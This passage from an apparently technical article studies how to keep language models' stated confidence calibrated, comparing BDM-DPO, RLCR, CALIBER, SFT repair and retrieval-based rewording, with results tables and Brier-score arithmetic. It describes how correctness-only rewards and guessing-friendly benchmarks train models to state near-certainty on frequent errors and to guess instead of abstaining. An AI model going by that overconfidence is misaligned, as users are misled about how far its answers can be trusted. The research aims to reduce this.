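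Few developers train for eight epochs, though, and stopping ordinary DPO after one achieves nearly as much. Ordinary DPO had an ECE of 0.282 after its first epoch, while BDM-DPO's rose from 0.279 to 0.332 by the eighth epoch and 0.363 by the tenth. The ceiling therefore slows the loss of calibration but doesn't stop it. On Qwen3 8B, where ordinary DPO's token margins had not grown uncontrollably, the ceiling made little difference.

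BDM-DPO did not lower scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The model scored 62.7% with the ceiling and 61.8% with ordinary DPO. But the training doesn't depend on whether an answer is right, so it can restrain confidence without being able to tie it to correctness.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

When a program can check the answers, the reward can also depend on how accurate the model's stated confidence is. This works only if the model gets the highest expected reward by stating the true probability that its answer is correct. A rule for scoring stated probabilities that has this property is called a *proper scoring rule*.

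The *Brier score* is one such rule. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is lowest at q = p. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, stating 0.6 costs 0.24 on average and stating 1.0 costs 0.40.

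The difference between stated confidence and correctness must be squared, because a penalty equal to the plain difference would teach the model to claim certainty. For an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, the average penalty would be 0.48 for stating 0.6 but only 0.40 for stating 1.0.

A Brier penalty alone would have another flaw. A model could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, whereas a real attempt with a 60% chance of success, stated with 60% confidence, would receive an average penalty of 0.24. RLCR, introduced by Damani and colleagues in 2025, therefore subtracts the Brier penalty from the ordinary reward of 1 for a right answer. If the model's stated confidence matches its chance p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model still gains by getting more answers right.

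*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) asks the model for its confidence twice, before it reasons and after it answers. The target for the first confidence is the share of the model's attempts at the question that succeed, and the target for the second is whether that answer is right. If the model solves a problem in five of eight attempts, the first target is 0.625 for all eight, and the second is 1 for the five correct answers and 0 for the other three.

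The CALIBER paper compares its method with simplified versions of earlier ones, using models with 7 and 30 billion parameters trained on mathematics problems with numerical answers. In one of these simplified versions, CoCA-lite, the model states its confidence only before it answers.

| Training | 7B: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | 30B: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.208 | 0.644 | 76.1% | 0.137 | 0.609 | 75.1% |
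| RLVR, correctness only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 78.9% | 0.162 | 0.528 | 83.3% |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 | 82.6% |
| CoCA-lite | 0.070 | 0.681 | 80.1% | 0.023 | 0.508 | 82.8% |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 78.0% | 0.022 | 0.797 | 81.7% |

Training with a reward for correctness alone made stated confidence almost useless for finding errors. Adding the Brier term reversed this and lowered accuracy by less than two points. On the larger model, RLCR did about as well as CALIBER, so most of the benefit there came from the scoring rule, not the second estimate.

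The exact figures are probably too favorable, because Finlay and colleagues used the same test problems to choose which checkpoint of each model to report. Results on other subjects avoid this problem. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, CALIBER's ECE was 0.082 for the smaller model and 0.111 for the larger one, compared with 0.317 and 0.418 after correctness-only training.

SimpleQA was much harder, and the models answered only about 5% of its questions correctly. After correctness-only training, the larger model's ECE on SimpleQA was 0.942, which implies that it stated about 99% confidence on average. CALIBER reduced the ECE to 0.399, but the model still stated far more confidence than its accuracy justified.

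Accuracy can also drop outside the training subject. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the larger model scored 59.9% after correctness-only training, 58.0% after CALIBER, and 42.8% after RLCR.

These methods need answers that a program can check, which rules out most of the requests preference training is meant to handle. They also train only the confidence number the model states. This experiment did not test whether the model's wording became more cautious when that number was low.

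### Repairing confidence after training

Developers can also leave reinforcement learning as it is and repair the model's confidence afterwards. The SFT run that greatly improved Qwen3 4B's calibration in the comparison by Xie and colleagues worked this way. For mathematics and trivia, the researchers trained the model on its own correct solutions. They also trained it to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether an answer was right.

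Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 92.5% to 94.6% when the researchers trained the model on its own solutions, but fell to 83.1% when they used the data set's original solutions.

The repair made confidence more useful for deciding when to look up an answer. Xie and colleagues had the model look up a trivia question whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Before the repair, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%, because most confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After the repair, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the repaired model looked up 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain that looking up all of them would have given.

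However, the training and test questions came from the same seven tasks, so the repair may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks. SFT can also make a model's outputs much less varied, so a developer should check for that too.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that rewords a language model's answers without training the model. The system estimates how confident an answer sounds, then corrects that estimate using a curve fitted to answers known to be right or wrong. It looks up hedges that convey the corrected level of confidence, and another language model rewrites the answer with them. If answers that sound 90% certain are right 60% of the time, the rewritten ones should sound about 60% certain.

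In tests on five open models, this method improved calibration by up to 58% on familiar kinds of questions. Language models rather than people judged how confident each hedge sounded. When the system starts from wording alone, it gives similar hedges to right and wrong answers that sound equally confident. It can use token probabilities or agreement between samples instead, but this requires generating several answers.

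### Helpfulness, empty hedging and guessing

Users may find calibrated answers less helpful, since raters dislike hedges. The stable benchmark scores for PPO-M and PPO-C are only mildly reassuring, because those benchmarks measure the quality of general answers, not how readers react to an admission of doubt. A developer who calibrates a model and then runs ordinary preference training could also lose the calibration, because an uncorrected reward model would give hedged answers lower scores. It seems safer to calibrate last or to correct the reward model first.

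A more serious worry is that a model will learn to hedge everything. Huang and colleagues saw this when they instructed Llama 3 8B Instruct to express uncertainty. Near-certain errors fell by only 5.6%, while the model kept just 65.2% of its right answers. With CoCA-lite, the larger model showed a subtler form of the problem, because its confidence hardly varied between answers.

A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, discourages a model from stating its average accuracy as its confidence on every question, but expected calibration error (ECE) does not. Suppose a model is right on 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Stating 0.6 every time gives a perfect ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. Stating 0.9 on easy questions and 0.3 on hard ones also gives an ECE of zero, but lowers the Brier score to 0.15. Training on the Brier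 score therefore rewards a model for distinguishing easy questions from hard ones.

Tests that reward guessing can undo some of this work. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores none. Developers who select models by such scores will favour models that guess, and RLVR with the same scoring directly trains models to guess. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer would make guessing worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

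RLCR's reward doesn't train the model to abstain either. If the model has probability p of being correct and reports that as its confidence, its expected reward is p². This is never negative, so answering always does at least as well as abstaining for a reward of zero. The model learns to give weak guesses low confidence, and the developer still has to decide when to withhold an answer.

### Use over repeated rounds

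None of these experiments repeated full rounds of preference training with newly collected labels. BDM-DPO trained for ten epochs on the same pairs. PPO-M, PPO-C, RLCR and CALIBER trained on fresh answers from the current policy, but each in a single run with a fixed reward model or checker. The SFT repair was also a single run.

The formula for repeated rounds suggests that the choice of scoring rule would matter more with each round. Suppose β = 0.1, the reference model is reset after every round, and the answer is right 60% of the time. Under the Brier score, stating 0.6 scores 0.16 better on average than stating 1.0, so each round would multiply the odds of stating 0.6 rather than 1.0 by about 5, or by about 120 over three rounds. Under the plain difference, stating 1.0 scores 0.08 better, so three rounds would multiply the odds of stating 1.0 rather than 0.6 by about 11.

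This assumes the answer's chance of being right stays at 60%. If training raises that chance to 80%, the confidence learned in earlier rounds will be too low until the model trains on newly checked answers.
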